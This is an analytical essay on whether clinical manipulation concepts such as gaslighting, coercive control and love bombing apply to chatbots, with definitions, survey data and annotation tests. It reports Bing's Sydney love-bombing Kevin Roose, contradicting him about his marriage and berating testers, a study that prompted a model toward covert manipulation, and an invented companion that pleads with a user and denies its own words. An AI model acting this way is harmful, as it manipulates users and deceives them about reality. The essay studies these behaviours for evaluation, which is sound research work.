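# When clinical manipulation concepts apply to chatbots: relationship, dependence and power

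## Why it is disputed whether a chatbot can manipulate in the clinical sense

On 14 February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent about two hours talking to the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing. Only a small group of testers had access to it then. He published the transcript with a column, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). Roose began with ordinary questions, then asked about the chatbot's "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people repress. After about an hour, the chatbot said that its name was Sydney, the developers' code name for the project, and that it loved him.

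Roose objected that he and the chatbot had only just met. He said he suspected "love-bombing", a popular term for winning someone over with a sudden flood of affection, and asked whether it had an ulterior motive. The chatbot replied that its only motive was love. He tried to change the subject and mentioned that he was married. He added that he and his wife had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner, but the chatbot said that the dinner had been boring and that he and his wife did not love each other. When he assured the chatbot that he was not in love with it, it insisted that he was.

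Robin Stern, a psychoanalyst who wrote *The Gaslight Effect*, discussed the conversation three months later in *Can AI Gaslight You?* (2023). She defines gaslighting as manipulating someone "by psychological means into questioning their own reality", and lists a need to control, an act of manipulation and a power dynamic among its components. She found concrete examples of gaslighting behaviour in what Sydney wrote, but not a gaslighting relationship, because the conversation lasted about two hours and had a definite start and finish.

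That makes her verdict sound more settled than it is. Elsewhere in the same article she writes that AI has already gaslit people, and she worries about what similar lines would do to a teenager who was struggling with friendships. The transcript supports both readings. Stern told Fortune that gaslighting is not the same as disagreeing, and the chatbot does seem to have done more than disagree when it flatly contradicted Roose about his own marriage, since he knew the facts and it had no access to them. But nothing Roose typed suggests that he came to doubt his marriage, although he had trouble sleeping afterwards. He had also pushed the chatbot on purpose to find its limits, and he could have closed the browser window at any point. Another episode from the same week is harder to tell from a stubborn error. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot insisted to testers that the year was 2022,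 and told them to "change their attitude" when they corrected it.

Stern's reason for withholding the stronger description applied to a single evening. It doesn't apply to a user who comes back every night for months. The question is then what else must be true of the user, the chatbot and the company behind it for a term such as gaslighting to fit, and whether those things can be true when one party is a program.

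### Manipulation and clinical labels

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and from coercion, which removes options or penalizes them so heavily that no reasonable person would choose them. Manipulation leaves the options open. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of theories, quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Some theories in the survey treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning, others as trickery and others as pressure. Each has trouble with cases that some people consider clear, such as nagging for the trickery theory and misdirection for the pressure theory. Several philosophers therefore accept either trickery or pressure as manipulation. For someone who has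 to label conversations, the practical choice is to define manipulation as influence that works by trickery or by pressure short of coercion, in place of honest reasons.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind nevertheless built a test from a definition. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Those in the experimental groups discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds. In one version, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative cues; in another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. They counted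 the cues in the replies and separately measured whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of cues did not consistently predict whether the model succeeded in changing them, so finding a manipulative tactic in a transcript does not show that it affected the user.

Some argue that a program cannot manipulate anyone because it has no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. One is to drop intention from the definition, and another is to keep it and say that software exerts only a "manipulation-like" influence. On the philosopher Michael Klenk's account, an influencer manipulates when it does not care whether its method shows the other person any good reasons. A further reply faults the designer for taking too little care to prevent such influence. A strict intent requirement is also hard to apply to people, since young children seem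 able to manipulate long before they can form elaborate plans.

The looser views are easier to use for coding because an annotator can examine how a message works but cannot inspect an intention. Asking the chatbot produces only more generated text, so Sydney's denial of an ulterior motive doesn't establish whether there was one. In the DeepMind experiments, the researchers wrote the covert goal into the model's instructions, so at least some of the relevant intentions may belong to people outside the conversation. Stern's definition is stricter because it includes a need to control, and it is unclear what would count as such a need in a language model.

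A *clinical label* is a name from clinical or domestic-abuse writing for a manipulative pattern. Examples include gaslighting and coercive control, a sustained pattern by which one person dominates another's daily life. The word gaslighting goes back to a 1938 play and a 1944 film in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she is losing her mind. Cleveland Clinic uses it for ongoing unhealthy behaviours in a relationship, including relationships at work. The philosophers' survey lists it as a tactic of making someone doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. What happens in a single evening could fit the survey's description but not the clinic's, which requires ongoing behaviour. Much of the disagreement about chatbots comes from using the same word for a conversational tactic and for an ongoing pattern in a relationship.

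Because of this history, a clinical label has *preconditions*, or facts about the parties that it presupposes, such as a relationship, dependence or unequal power. "Power" also has two uses here. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, classes all manipulation as a form of power because it gets people to do things they were not at first inclined to do. In that sense, any successful trick is an exercise of power. Stern's "power dynamic" seems to exist between the two people and outlast any single trick.

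Researchers who label conversations in bulk use a *codebook*, a set of written definitions and rules for choosing labels. The benchmark *CogManip* (2026), for example, divides chatbot manipulation into 15 strategies under three headings: distorting information or judgment, exploiting emotions and vulnerabilities, and pursuing hidden aims by strategic manoeuvre. It groups the strategies by how the influence works. A codebook that also contains clinical labels has to take into account who is exchanging the messages and what has gone on between them before.

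### The layers of a chatbot

That further question is awkward because what the user sees as one speaker has several parts, which different people may control. The *provider* is the company that deploys and maintains the chatbot, whether or not it trained the model. For example, Microsoft was the provider of Bing's chatbot, although OpenAI supplied the underlying technology.

| Layer | What it is | Who usually sets it |
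|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained language model that produces the replies | The company that trained it |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages | The provider |
| Memory store | Saved information about the user, which the software feeds back to the model in later conversations | The provider's software, often with some control for the user |
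| Persona | The named character that the chatbot presents | The provider, the user or both |
| App | The program the user opens, with its features and limits | The provider |

*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue, reproduces a system prompt for a "warm, witty AI companion" from a company called AveraLabs. Under the prompt's instructions, every call starts fresh and the model must not imply any earlier acquaintance, including with phrases such as "welcome back". In this case, whether the companion talks as though it shared a past with the user depends on an instruction that someone at the company could delete.

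The character can also change while the model stays the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (2026) describes a procedure that can change a role-play system's stored memories, its lasting instructions on behaviour, and the rule that selects memories and guidance for each reply, but does not change the model's parameters. A fixed record of the character's identity and relationship boundaries takes precedence over anything the system infers later.

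Some users set several layers themselves. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) documents people who build their own companions from general-purpose models. One participant, aged 26, had related to Anthropic's Claude as a romantic partner for six months, using the official app with external memory. Some users in the study keep a persona's records independent of any single model, so that they can move the character from one company's model to another's. Some also use timers that call the model when they have sent nothing. For such users the table above is only partly right, since the company may have supplied little more than the model.

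The layers can conflict, as they did with Sydney. Microsoft's system prompt told the model to identify itself as Bing Search and not to disclose the alias Sydney, but the model had picked up the name during training. Roose therefore met a persona that the system prompt was meant to suppress. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why it had declared its love, and suggested that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. Microsoft soon limited chats to five turns per session, which changed what users could experience through the app but did not require an explanation of what had happened in the model.

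### Who uses chatbots for company

A *general assistant* is a chatbot that its provider offers for tasks of all kinds, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A *companion chatbot* is one that the provider designs, or the user uses, for continuing social or romantic interaction. Replika, whose users can pick a name, an avatar and a type of relationship, is the best-known product of that kind. The definition has to include use as well as design because the product's category is a poor guide to what any given user does with it. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with ChatGPT or Replika, and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant and some confided in ChatGPT. Earlier research that they cite estimated that around a fifth of ChatGPT users treat it as a social and emotional companion, and that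 around a tenth of Replika users have practical purposes.

The Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Using them for company is less common. A survey in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with systems such as the general assistants ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the AI a friend.

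The figures are higher among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, respondents were more likely to rate their AI companionship as middling than as high or low quality, though almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

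These surveys asked different questions of different populations, so their percentages cannot be read as a trend. A figure for "used as a companion" also does not distinguish one evening's conversation from six months of nightly conversation, and Stern's verdict depended on that difference.

### An invented case: Mara

Mara, an invented user, has talked to a companion app for about an hour every night for five months, or roughly 150 hours. The app has *persistent memory* switched on, so it stores information about her and feeds it back to the model in later conversations. She sees two friends once a month.

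When Mara says goodnight, the chatbot pleads with her to stay. Once, it denies saying something it had said. In the fourth month the provider releases an update and the chatbot's personality changes, but she keeps using the app.

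## What each clinical concept requires before it applies

Mara has used her companion app for five months. The chatbot pleads with her when she says goodnight, and it once denied something it had said. Either behavior might earn a clinical label, but whether a label fits depends partly on what must already be true of the two parties for it to apply. The writers who coined or popularized these terms seldom list those conditions, so anyone judging a case has to infer them from the definitions.

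### Reading a definition for its preconditions

Merriam-Webster, which made gaslighting its word of the year for 2022, defines it as psychological manipulation, "usually over an extended period of time", that causes victims to question their own thoughts, perceptions or memories and typically leads to confusion, loss of confidence and dependency on the perpetrator (reprinted in Philosophy News, 2022). On this definition, manipulation that leaves the victim's self-trust intact is not gaslighting. A short episode can count, since the manipulation only usually lasts a long time. Dependency is a typical result, so the victim need not have depended on anyone beforehand. The entry's second sense, grossly misleading someone, especially for one's own advantage, presupposes almost nothing about the parties.

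The general method is to remove one fact from a case, keep the rest the same, and ask what changes. If the label no longer fits the author's definition, the fact is a *constitutive precondition*. If the label still fits but the tactic would work less well or do less damage, the fact is a *causal precondition*. If the label and the damage both stay but an observer could no longer recognise what happened, the fact is an *evidential precondition*. McDonald (2024), in *Communicative Gaslighting*, treats repetition roughly as an evidential precondition. She writes that gaslighting often extends over many incidents and that the moral character of a single act is best understood in the context of the pattern. On her account, a single act can already be gaslighting, but an outsider may need the pattern to recognise it.

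When a definition says that a feature is "always" present, it suggests that the concept by definition requires that feature, while "almost always" and "frequently" do not. Authors sometimes use these words loosely, and some of the definitions below can be read two ways.

### Gaslighting in four accounts

Robin Stern, who declined to call Roose's evening with Sydney a gaslighting relationship, builds most of her requirements into the definition. In *Domestic Violence and Abuse*, she describes emotional abuse "repeated over time" in which the gaslighter is the more powerful person in a relationship. The target idealizes the gaslighter and wants his approval, and Stern adds that even a small need for approval makes a person susceptible. Susceptibility concerns how well the tactic works, so this need is best read as a cause of the tactic's success.

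Stern's power condition can be met even if the gaslighter starts with no hold over the target. Stern (2022) writes in *Identify “The Gaslight Effect” And Reclaim Your Reality* that he has power both because he asserts it and because the target gives it to him, so he can gain a hold over her as she begins to defer to him. She finds the pattern between colleagues, friends and siblings as well as between doctors and patients. Stern seems to waver on intent. In an interview on the podcast Mind Wide Open, she spoke of causing someone "with intent" to second-guess their reality, and then said that people don't always know they are doing it. The two remarks are compatible if the gaslighter has a motive he doesn't recognise. In her own example, he believes he is saving the target from herself, but he is acting on a need to be right.

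The philosopher Kate Abramson also holds that gaslighting requires an aim, though the aim can be unconscious. In the 2014 article that Philosophy News quotes, the gaslighter "tries (consciously or not)" to make someone feel that her reactions, perceptions, memories or beliefs are utterly without grounds. Gaslighting "almost always" involves multiple incidents over long stretches and "frequently" involves isolation. Indiana University's *On Gaslighting*, a page about her later book, describes gaslighting as a form of interpersonal interaction, which is a weaker requirement than a continuing relationship. Abramson treats unequal power as a tool. Kirkus Reviews quotes her view that sexist and racist norms can frame gaslighting and give the gaslighter leverage, so these norms have a causal role in her account.

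Sweet (2019), in *The Sociology of Gaslighting*, defines gaslighting as a set of attempts to create a "surreal" social environment by making the other person in an intimate relationship seem or feel crazy. She interviewed 43 women from domestic violence support groups in and around Chicago, all of whom described some degree of it. One man hid his girlfriend's phone and told her that she had lost it. Another lied about the colour of the shirt he had worn the day before. Sweet argues that intimacy, or an institutional tie, binds the victim to the perpetrator so that she cannot simply dismiss what he tells her. This explains why intimacy makes gaslighting effective, but her definition makes intimacy a requirement, even though she accepts elsewhere in the article that gaslighting occurs in other kinds of relationship. Her later Scientific American essay, *How Gaslighting Manipulates Reality*,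 extends the concept further beyond couples. It adopts the term "structural gaslighting" for telling people who had watched a police officer murder George Floyd that he died of existing medical conditions.

Sweet is less clear about whether gaslighting requires unequal power. She writes that gaslighting becomes "consequential" when abusers use social inequalities against their victims, meaning that it damages their sense of reality, autonomy, mobility, identity and social supports. On this reading, inequality is a cause of the harm. She also writes that gaslighting "could not exist" without inequities in social, political and economic power, which makes inequality part of what gaslighting is. Her interviews can't be used to choose between these readings because every woman in the sample had experienced the tactics. A test would need cases in which someone without a social advantage tried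 the same tactics. The first reading fits better with her concession that anyone can use manipulative tactics against anyone else.

Willis Klein, a psychology researcher at McGill University, defines gaslighting by its effect. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, he describes it as one person causing another to doubt their own thoughts, feelings, memories and beliefs. That definition alone would also cover a good teacher, who causes students to doubt some of their beliefs. The theory Klein developed with Suzanne Wood and Jennifer Bartz, summarized in McGill University's *Researchers delve into how gaslighting works* (2025), adds further requirements. People predict what will happen around them and adjust their expectations when something surprises them. A gaslighter surprises someone who trusts him and then suggests that her surprise comes from a poor grip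 on reality. After enough repetitions, she comes to believe him. The review *Workplace gaslighting* attributes the gaslighter's influence to the way people rely on those close to them to check their views of themselves and the world. Closeness, reliance and repetition therefore all help cause the effect. Klein thinks gaslighting could happen to anyone who trusts the wrong person, so it requires no special vulnerability.

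The wider literature also varies in how it defines gaslighting, so a judge who cites "the definition of gaslighting" is choosing one of several. *Defining Gaslighting in Gender-Based Violence*, a systematic review, counted the terms that studies use to explain gaslighting. The most common was manipulation, with 30 uses, then psychological abuse, with 22. Twelve studies called it an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower, and only five called it control or coercive control.

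### Four other concepts

**Coercive control.** The sociologist Evan Stark popularized this term with *Coercive Control* (2007), a book about how men entrap women in personal life through intimidation, isolation and detailed regulation of their daily conduct. The term refers to a course of conduct between people whose lives are bound together, so a relationship and repetition are both part of the definition. Coercive control has also been an offence in England since 2015. One of Sweet's interviewees, whom she calls Susan, had a partner who told their children that she was crazy, followed her when she went out, monitored her calls and messages, and phoned her friends to check on her. He also cut the telephone line so that she could not call the police. None of these acts alone would be coercive control, and the pattern would remain if any one of them were missing.

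Sweet cites Stark for the point that manipulative tactics become abusive only within relations of power. For Stark, coercive control requires both unequal power and the aim of domination. Dependence helps the control work but is not part of the concept, and the abuser may have had to create it. An abuser who takes a woman's money or cuts her off from friends makes her dependent, which makes his next demand harder to refuse.

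**Traumatic bonding.** The psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter introduced this concept in 1981 to explain why some women remain strongly attached to men who abuse them. It requires an imbalance of power and abuse that alternates with kinder treatment. Unlike the other labels, which describe what the other person does, traumatic bonding describes the victim's attachment, so it doesn't depend on the abuser's intent.

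An attachment is a traumatic bond only if it grew out of intermittent abuse under unequal power. These two requirements are constitutive even though they are also causes of the bond, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Evidence that a user is intensely attached to a chatbot therefore meets at most half of what the label requires. Here too, dependence grows as the bond forms, as the weaker party comes to feel less able to manage alone and so needs the stronger one more.

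Klein describes **love bombing** as affection more intense than in ordinary relationships, often with large gifts and extravagant plans for the distant future. He and his colleagues used Reddit and Facebook to recruit 65 people who believed that a romantic partner had gaslit them. Most, but not all, of those relationships had begun with love bombing. The study had no comparison group of happy couples, so it does not show how often relationships that begin this intensely do not become harmful.

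Love bombing comes at the start of a relationship, so the concept doesn't require an established one. Klein's description also leaves out any motive, although Roose had one in mind when he asked Sydney whether it was love-bombing him. Without a motive, early love bombing and sincere infatuation may look identical for weeks. Often only later behavior distinguishes them, so repetition is needed as evidence before the label is applied. The popular sense of the term also requires an ulterior motive, which makes the label stricter and much harder for an annotator to apply.

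The therapist Susan Forward popularized the term **emotional blackmail** in *Emotional Blackmail* (1997). It describes someone close to the target threatening, openly or by implication, to punish her if she does not do what he wants. The concept therefore requires a close relationship, a demand and a threat. A request without a threat does not qualify, even if it is pathetic or tiresome. In Forward's sequence, a demand meets resistance, pressure and a threat follow, the target complies, and the pattern repeats. Because the repetition comes after the target has complied, a first threat can already qualify. Later threats mainly help an observer distinguish blackmail from a single bad quarrel.

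Emotional blackmail does not require the blackmailer to be the stronger party. People threaten to fall ill or break down emotionally, and these threats work because the target would feel guilty. They work better the more the target needs the relationship, so dependence contributes to their effect.

In the table below, "intent" means any aim at control, compliance or undermining the target, whether or not the person is conscious of it.

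| Concept and source | Relationship | Repetition | Dependence | Unequal power | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaslighting (Stern) | Constitutive | Constitutive | Causal | Constitutive, though the target may confer it | Constitutive |
| Gaslighting (Abramson) | Causal | Causal | Absent | Causal | Constitutive |
| Gaslighting (Sweet) | Constitutive | Constitutive | Causal | Causal, on the likelier reading | Constitutive |
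| Gaslighting (Klein) | Causal | Causal | Causal | Absent | Absent |
| Coercive control (Evan Stark) | Constitutive | Constitutive | Causal | Constitutive | Constitutive |
| Traumatic bonding (Dutton and Painter) | Constitutive | Constitutive | Causal | Constitutive | Absent |
| Love bombing (Klein) | Absent | Evidential | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Emotional blackmail (Forward) | Constitutive | Evidential | Causal | Absent | Constitutive |

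None of the eight definitions in the table requires prior dependence. A label therefore can't be rejected just because a user wasn't already dependent on the chatbot, even though dependence may be what worries people most. The gaslighting definitions differ from one another on everything else.

### The dispute over gaslighting

Much of that disagreement is about two questions: whether gaslighting has to build up over time between two people, and whether anyone has to intend it. *Normative Isolation* (Bagnoli, 2023) gives the most demanding answer to the first question. It follows the 1944 film step by step. Gregory and Paula begin on an equal footing. He deceives her about the lamps, contradicts what she reports seeing, and then questions her judgment in general. Paula argues back at first, but the seeming evidence against her accumulates, and Gregory makes her look deluded in front of friends.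 In the end she surrenders to him as the superior authority.

Bagnoli concludes that gaslighting is a cumulative relation that creates a bond of dependence. If she is right, a judge should not expect to find dependence or unequal power at the outset, because gaslighting produces both. She notes the objection that the couple were never equals, because Paula was an orphan who had witnessed her aunt's murder. Even so, the inequality at the end is of a different kind. Someone who gives in to a threat can still believe she has been wronged, but Paula accepts that her own claims no longer count. For Bagnoli, gaslighting succeeds only with this acquiescence, and its constitutive aim is domination. Isolation from people who might correct the story is also constitutive.

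Kirk-Giannini, in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, begins from the position of the victim. In the 1938 play, the husband tells his wife Bella that she cannot trust her perception of the lamps. If she believes him, she must conclude that something is badly wrong with how she forms beliefs. If she doesn't, she must conclude that her husband is not to be trusted, which will probably end the marriage. Kirk-Giannini thinks that this dilemma is what makes the episode gaslighting, whatever the husband intends. The full definition, which Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, restates before revising it, has four conditions. Speaker A gaslights hearer B about a claim *p* if and only if:

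1. A intentionally communicates *p* to B.
2. The truth of *p* would give B strong grounds for concluding that she lacks some basic epistemic competence, meaning a basic ability to form accurate beliefs in some domain, such as colour vision. B is aware of this, and A could work it out.
3. A has no belief, both correct and justified well enough for knowledge, that *p* is true or that B lacks the competence.
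4. B gives significant weight to A's testimony.

The only intention in the list is the intention to communicate *p*. One reason for leaving out other intentions is a case from Abramson's own article. A graduate student left her field of philosophy after many small incidents in which she felt ostracized because of her gender. When she gave her fellow students examples, they went through the examples one by one to "demonstrate" that she had misread each. The story leaves the other students' intentions unknown. Kirk-Giannini argues that they would be gaslighting her even if they did it out of sheer contrarianism.

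Another philosopher, Scott Hill, replied with a variation in which the target is an advanced ability. The student's peers know she is right, but tell her that women cannot do the statistical reasoning her examples require, and she begins to wonder whether they are correct. This also looks like gaslighting, although statistics is hardly a basic competence. Kirk-Giannini accepted the point and deleted "basic" from his definition. Without that word, the definition seems to cover ordinary disagreement too, such as one palaeontologist telling another that her view of how the dinosaurs died out is implausible.

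Disagreeing with a palaeontologist about a hard question does not by itself challenge her competence, because competent palaeontologists often get hard questions wrong. But people with good eyesight almost never mistake a yellow vase for a blue one in good light, so telling someone that the yellow vase they see is blue does challenge their eyesight. Kirk-Giannini uses the vase example to show that a single remark can be enough for gaslighting. He leaves open how strong a challenge must be in general.

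The same reasoning applies to Mara. If the chatbot denied writing a sentence from two minutes earlier, accepting the denial would give her good reason to worry about her memory. If the sentence was from the previous month, accepting the denial would give her very little reason to worry, since people often misremember the wording of old conversations. If she could scroll up and read the sentence, she might give the denial no weight, and the fourth condition would fail. Before applying this definition, an annotator needs to know how old the sentence was and whether Mara could reread it, but not why the chatbot denied writing it.

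### The case for requiring intent

Those who require an aim think Kirk-Giannini has lost what made gaslighting a distinct wrong. For Abramson, dismissing someone means failing to take her seriously, whereas gaslighting means trying to get her to stop taking herself seriously. Colleagues who dismiss a woman's report of harassment may do her real harm, but they have not thereby tried to make her stop taking herself seriously. Spear (2019) disagrees with Abramson about much else, but *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* also defines the gaslighter as someone who seeks control by undermining another person's idea of herself as an independent judge. The philosopher Cynthia Stark describes a manipulative form of gaslighting intended to undermine women by denying their testimony about harm. The gaslighter avoids the evidence and attributes defects of mind or character to the speaker.

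Bagnoli requires that a gaslighter aim to dominate, but not that he be fully aware of this aim. She writes that her argument does not depend on gaslighting being an intentional act, and that a gaslighter may be ambivalent or self-deceived. But she rejects the view that gaslighting is often unintentional, because it would blur the line between gaslighting and ordinary prejudice. Bystanders' biases may help a gaslighter, she argues, but only the perpetrator's aim of domination makes the case gaslighting.

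The defenders can also use unconscious aims to answer the graduate student's story, since her peers may have wanted to silence her without admitting it to themselves. McDonald finds this unsatisfactory because underlying desires are hard for anyone to observe, including the person who has them. Research on abuse has the same difficulty. In a 2014 survey that Sweet cites, almost 74% of 2,500 callers to the American domestic violence hotline said yes when asked whether a partner had ever "deliberately" done things to make them feel they were losing their mind. Their answers are good evidence of what the women experienced, but the women had to infer whether their partners acted deliberately.

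McDonald also considers blame. The philosopher Paul-Mikhail Catapang Podosky describes a woman who reports that a man brushed against her, and a colleague who replies in good faith that he is sure it was innocent. Podosky counts this as gaslighting because repeated replies like this are likely to make a woman doubt her own interpretations, though he limits unintentional gaslighting to targets from socially marginalized groups. McDonald objects that people use the word gaslighting as an accusation, yet the colleague might not be blameworthy. Her own definition is a compromise. The speaker must misrepresent something intentionally, which excludes honest speakers. The misrepresentation must also function to undermine the target's trust in her own faculties, but the speaker need not intend that effect.

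This compromise is attractive for judging people. The argument from blame is much weaker when the speaker is a chatbot, because few evaluators want to blame a language model, and any blame would fall on people at the company. The worry about losing a distinct concept still applies, because chatbots often make confident mistakes, and a large share of these could count as gaslighting under a definition that requires no aim. Kirk-Giannini's fourth condition excludes some of these cases. The testers who corrected Bing's chatbot about the year evidently gave little weight to what it said, so they were not gaslit, however much it insisted.

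### One remark by a stranger

Suppose a woman is looking at a yellow vase in a well-lit shop, and a stranger tells her once that it is blue. He has made a false remark, but he has no relationship with her, has no power over her, and does not repeat the claim.

| Account | Is the stranger's remark gaslighting? | What a chatbot would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stern | No, since there is no relationship and no repetition | An ongoing relationship with unequal power, and something that counts as a need to be right |
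| Sweet | No, since nothing ties her to him | A relationship of the kind she describes, and attempts to make the user seem or feel crazy |
| Bagnoli | No, since nothing has accumulated | An aim of domination, and the ability to give and demand reasons |
| Abramson | Possibly, if he is trying to make her distrust herself | An aim, conscious or not |
| McDonald | Yes, if he is lying and the lie functions to undermine her self-trust | Intentional misrepresentation with that function |
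| Klein | Only if she comes to doubt herself, which is unlikely | A user who trusts it and doubts herself as a result |
| Kirk-Giannini | Yes, if he doesn't know better and she gives his word significant weight | Something that counts as intentional communication, and a user who gives it weight |

Kirk-Giannini's verdict is the least comfortable, because his informal explanation of the dilemma depends on the victim having something to lose, which none of his four formal conditions requires. Bella could lose her marriage, whereas the woman in the shop can decide that the man is odd and walk away. A relationship still matters in his account, but its role is causal, since people usually give more weight to someone they know. A supporter of Bagnoli would reply that he has this backwards, and that the stranger has merely said something false and strange.

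All seven accounts concern what people do to one another, so none transfers directly to a chatbot. Bagnoli's is the hardest to apply because she treats power as something rational agents exercise on one another through reasons. Anyone applying her account would first have to decide that a language model is such an agent, or else find that somebody at the company aims to dominate. Abramson requires an aim, which can be unconscious, but calling a model's aim unconscious does not show that it has one. McDonald's functional test would suit a chatbot well, but she also requires intentional misrepresentation.

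Klein's and Kirk-Giannini's accounts are the easiest to apply to chatbots. Klein's definition requires an effect on the user, which can be measured, although it names "one person" as the cause. Kirk-Giannini's definition also refers to persons, and it requires the speaker to communicate intentionally and be in a position to know what the claim implies. A model that has no beliefs would easily meet his third condition, because it would have no justified true beliefs. An evaluator could replace his first condition with the requirement that the message plainly asserts *p*, and the rest would apply more or less as written. Anyone who uses this amended definition should say so, because readers may otherwise suppose that the chatbot has met the standard for a human gaslighter.

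### What a missing precondition does to a label

Only a missing constitutive precondition can rule a label out. If a causal precondition is missing, the label may still fit, but the judge should expect less harm. If an evidential precondition is missing, the judge should leave the label undecided until there is more data. When authors disagree about which kind a precondition is, as they do throughout the gaslighting rows, the judge has to state which account the verdict relies on.

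An evaluator needs all three parts of this rule to assess Mara's case. Stern's definition requires repeated undermining, and the chatbot denied its own words only once, so the denial is not gaslighting on that definition. The 150 hours of ordinary conversation don't count as repetition. On Klein's account, it could still be gaslighting if Mara came to doubt herself. She can check things with two friends, though only once a month, which should lower the expected harm a little. Nothing is known about what the chatbot wrote to her in the first weeks, so an evaluator who suspects love bombing should ask for those conversations before deciding.

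## How to tell whether user and chatbot have an ongoing relationship

Five of the eight definitions compared earlier require a relationship, so those five labels can fit Mara's case only if she and the chatbot have one. Researchers disagree about whether a person can have a relationship with a chatbot. According to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), some call these bonds parasocial, the term for a viewer's one-sided attachment to a television performer. Others speak of "artificial intimacy", and others study the effects without deciding whether there is a relationship. An annotator can't wait for them to agree, but can check whether the contact has the same structure as relationships between people.

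### Four tests

Robert Hinde, a British zoologist who later studied human relationships, described a relationship as a series of interactions between two individuals who know each other, in which past interactions and the expectation of future ones affect each new one. His description suggests four tests: whether contact is repeated, whether earlier exchanges affect later ones, whether future contact is expected, and whether the partner remains the same. In *The Code That Binds Us*, a paper on when relationships between people and AI assistants are appropriate, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) similarly expect long dialogues, repeated interaction and stored memories to give users a growing sense of "interpersonal continuity". They note that people usually need repeated interaction over time to form close, trusting bonds.

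| Test | What to look for in the logs | What to look for in the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated contact | Exchanges on separate days, over weeks or months | The date the user opened the account |
| Carry-over | Replies that use something from an earlier conversation | Whether memory is on, and what the app has stored |
| Expectation of future contact | Plans, regular hours, promises to report back | Notifications and scheduled messages |
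| Continuity of the partner | The same name, manner and recalled past before and after any gap or update | The persona's description, the model version and the dates of changes |

Repeated contact is best measured in days, because counts of messages or conversations can mislead. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites a ChatGPT user who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. The software may have recorded this as one conversation, but 300 hours take at least twelve and a half days. Message counts can also make a brief exchange look like repeated contact. In one study of chats donated by users, the timestamped histories had a median span of 0.1 days, which is too short to show repeated contact, however intense the exchange was.

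Nobody has established how long someone must use a chatbot before the two count as having a relationship. Manoli and colleagues recruited only people who had used their chatbot for at least a month, and a codebook could adopt that minimum as a convention. The relationship need not end if the user later chats less often, since earlier research they cite found that Replika users could still value the bond when they did.

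The user remembers earlier conversations whatever the settings are, but whether the chatbot retains anything from them has to be checked. A reply that uses a fact from last week is good evidence that it does, while a line such as "I missed you" is no evidence, because a model can produce it for a stranger. Users' impressions are a poor substitute for the logs. The longitudinal study *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) found that people's sense of how well the system remembered them depended not only on what the system could do, but also on how familiar it was to them, how much they had enjoyed talking to it and how much they had disclosed.

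After the system's memory failed, one participant in that study "switched to treating it more as speaking practice" and gave up trying to build a relationship. Such a user may keep coming back, but only as people return to a dictionary. Evidence that a user expects further contact should therefore show that they treat the chatbot as a partner, as when they promise to tell it how an interview went. "See you tomorrow" from the chatbot matters only for what it leads the user to expect. On the chatbot's side, the nearest thing to an expectation is a scheduled message, and the app's software stores the schedule.

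Continuity of the partner is the hardest test to apply because a chatbot's model, persona and memory store can each change. Namvarpour and colleagues collected Reddit posts in which users described copying old conversations into new accounts to keep a character going. One user wrote that a character recreated on another service "would not feel like the same companion I had known". Another compared an update to an unwanted breakup. An annotator should record which of the three parts stayed the same and whether the user treats the result as the same partner.

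The user's feelings alone can't show whether user and chatbot have an ongoing relationship. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that people's perceptions of their own AI companions predicted how they saw a generic chatbot that the researchers gave them. A user's warmth towards a new chatbot may therefore come from their experience with an earlier one.

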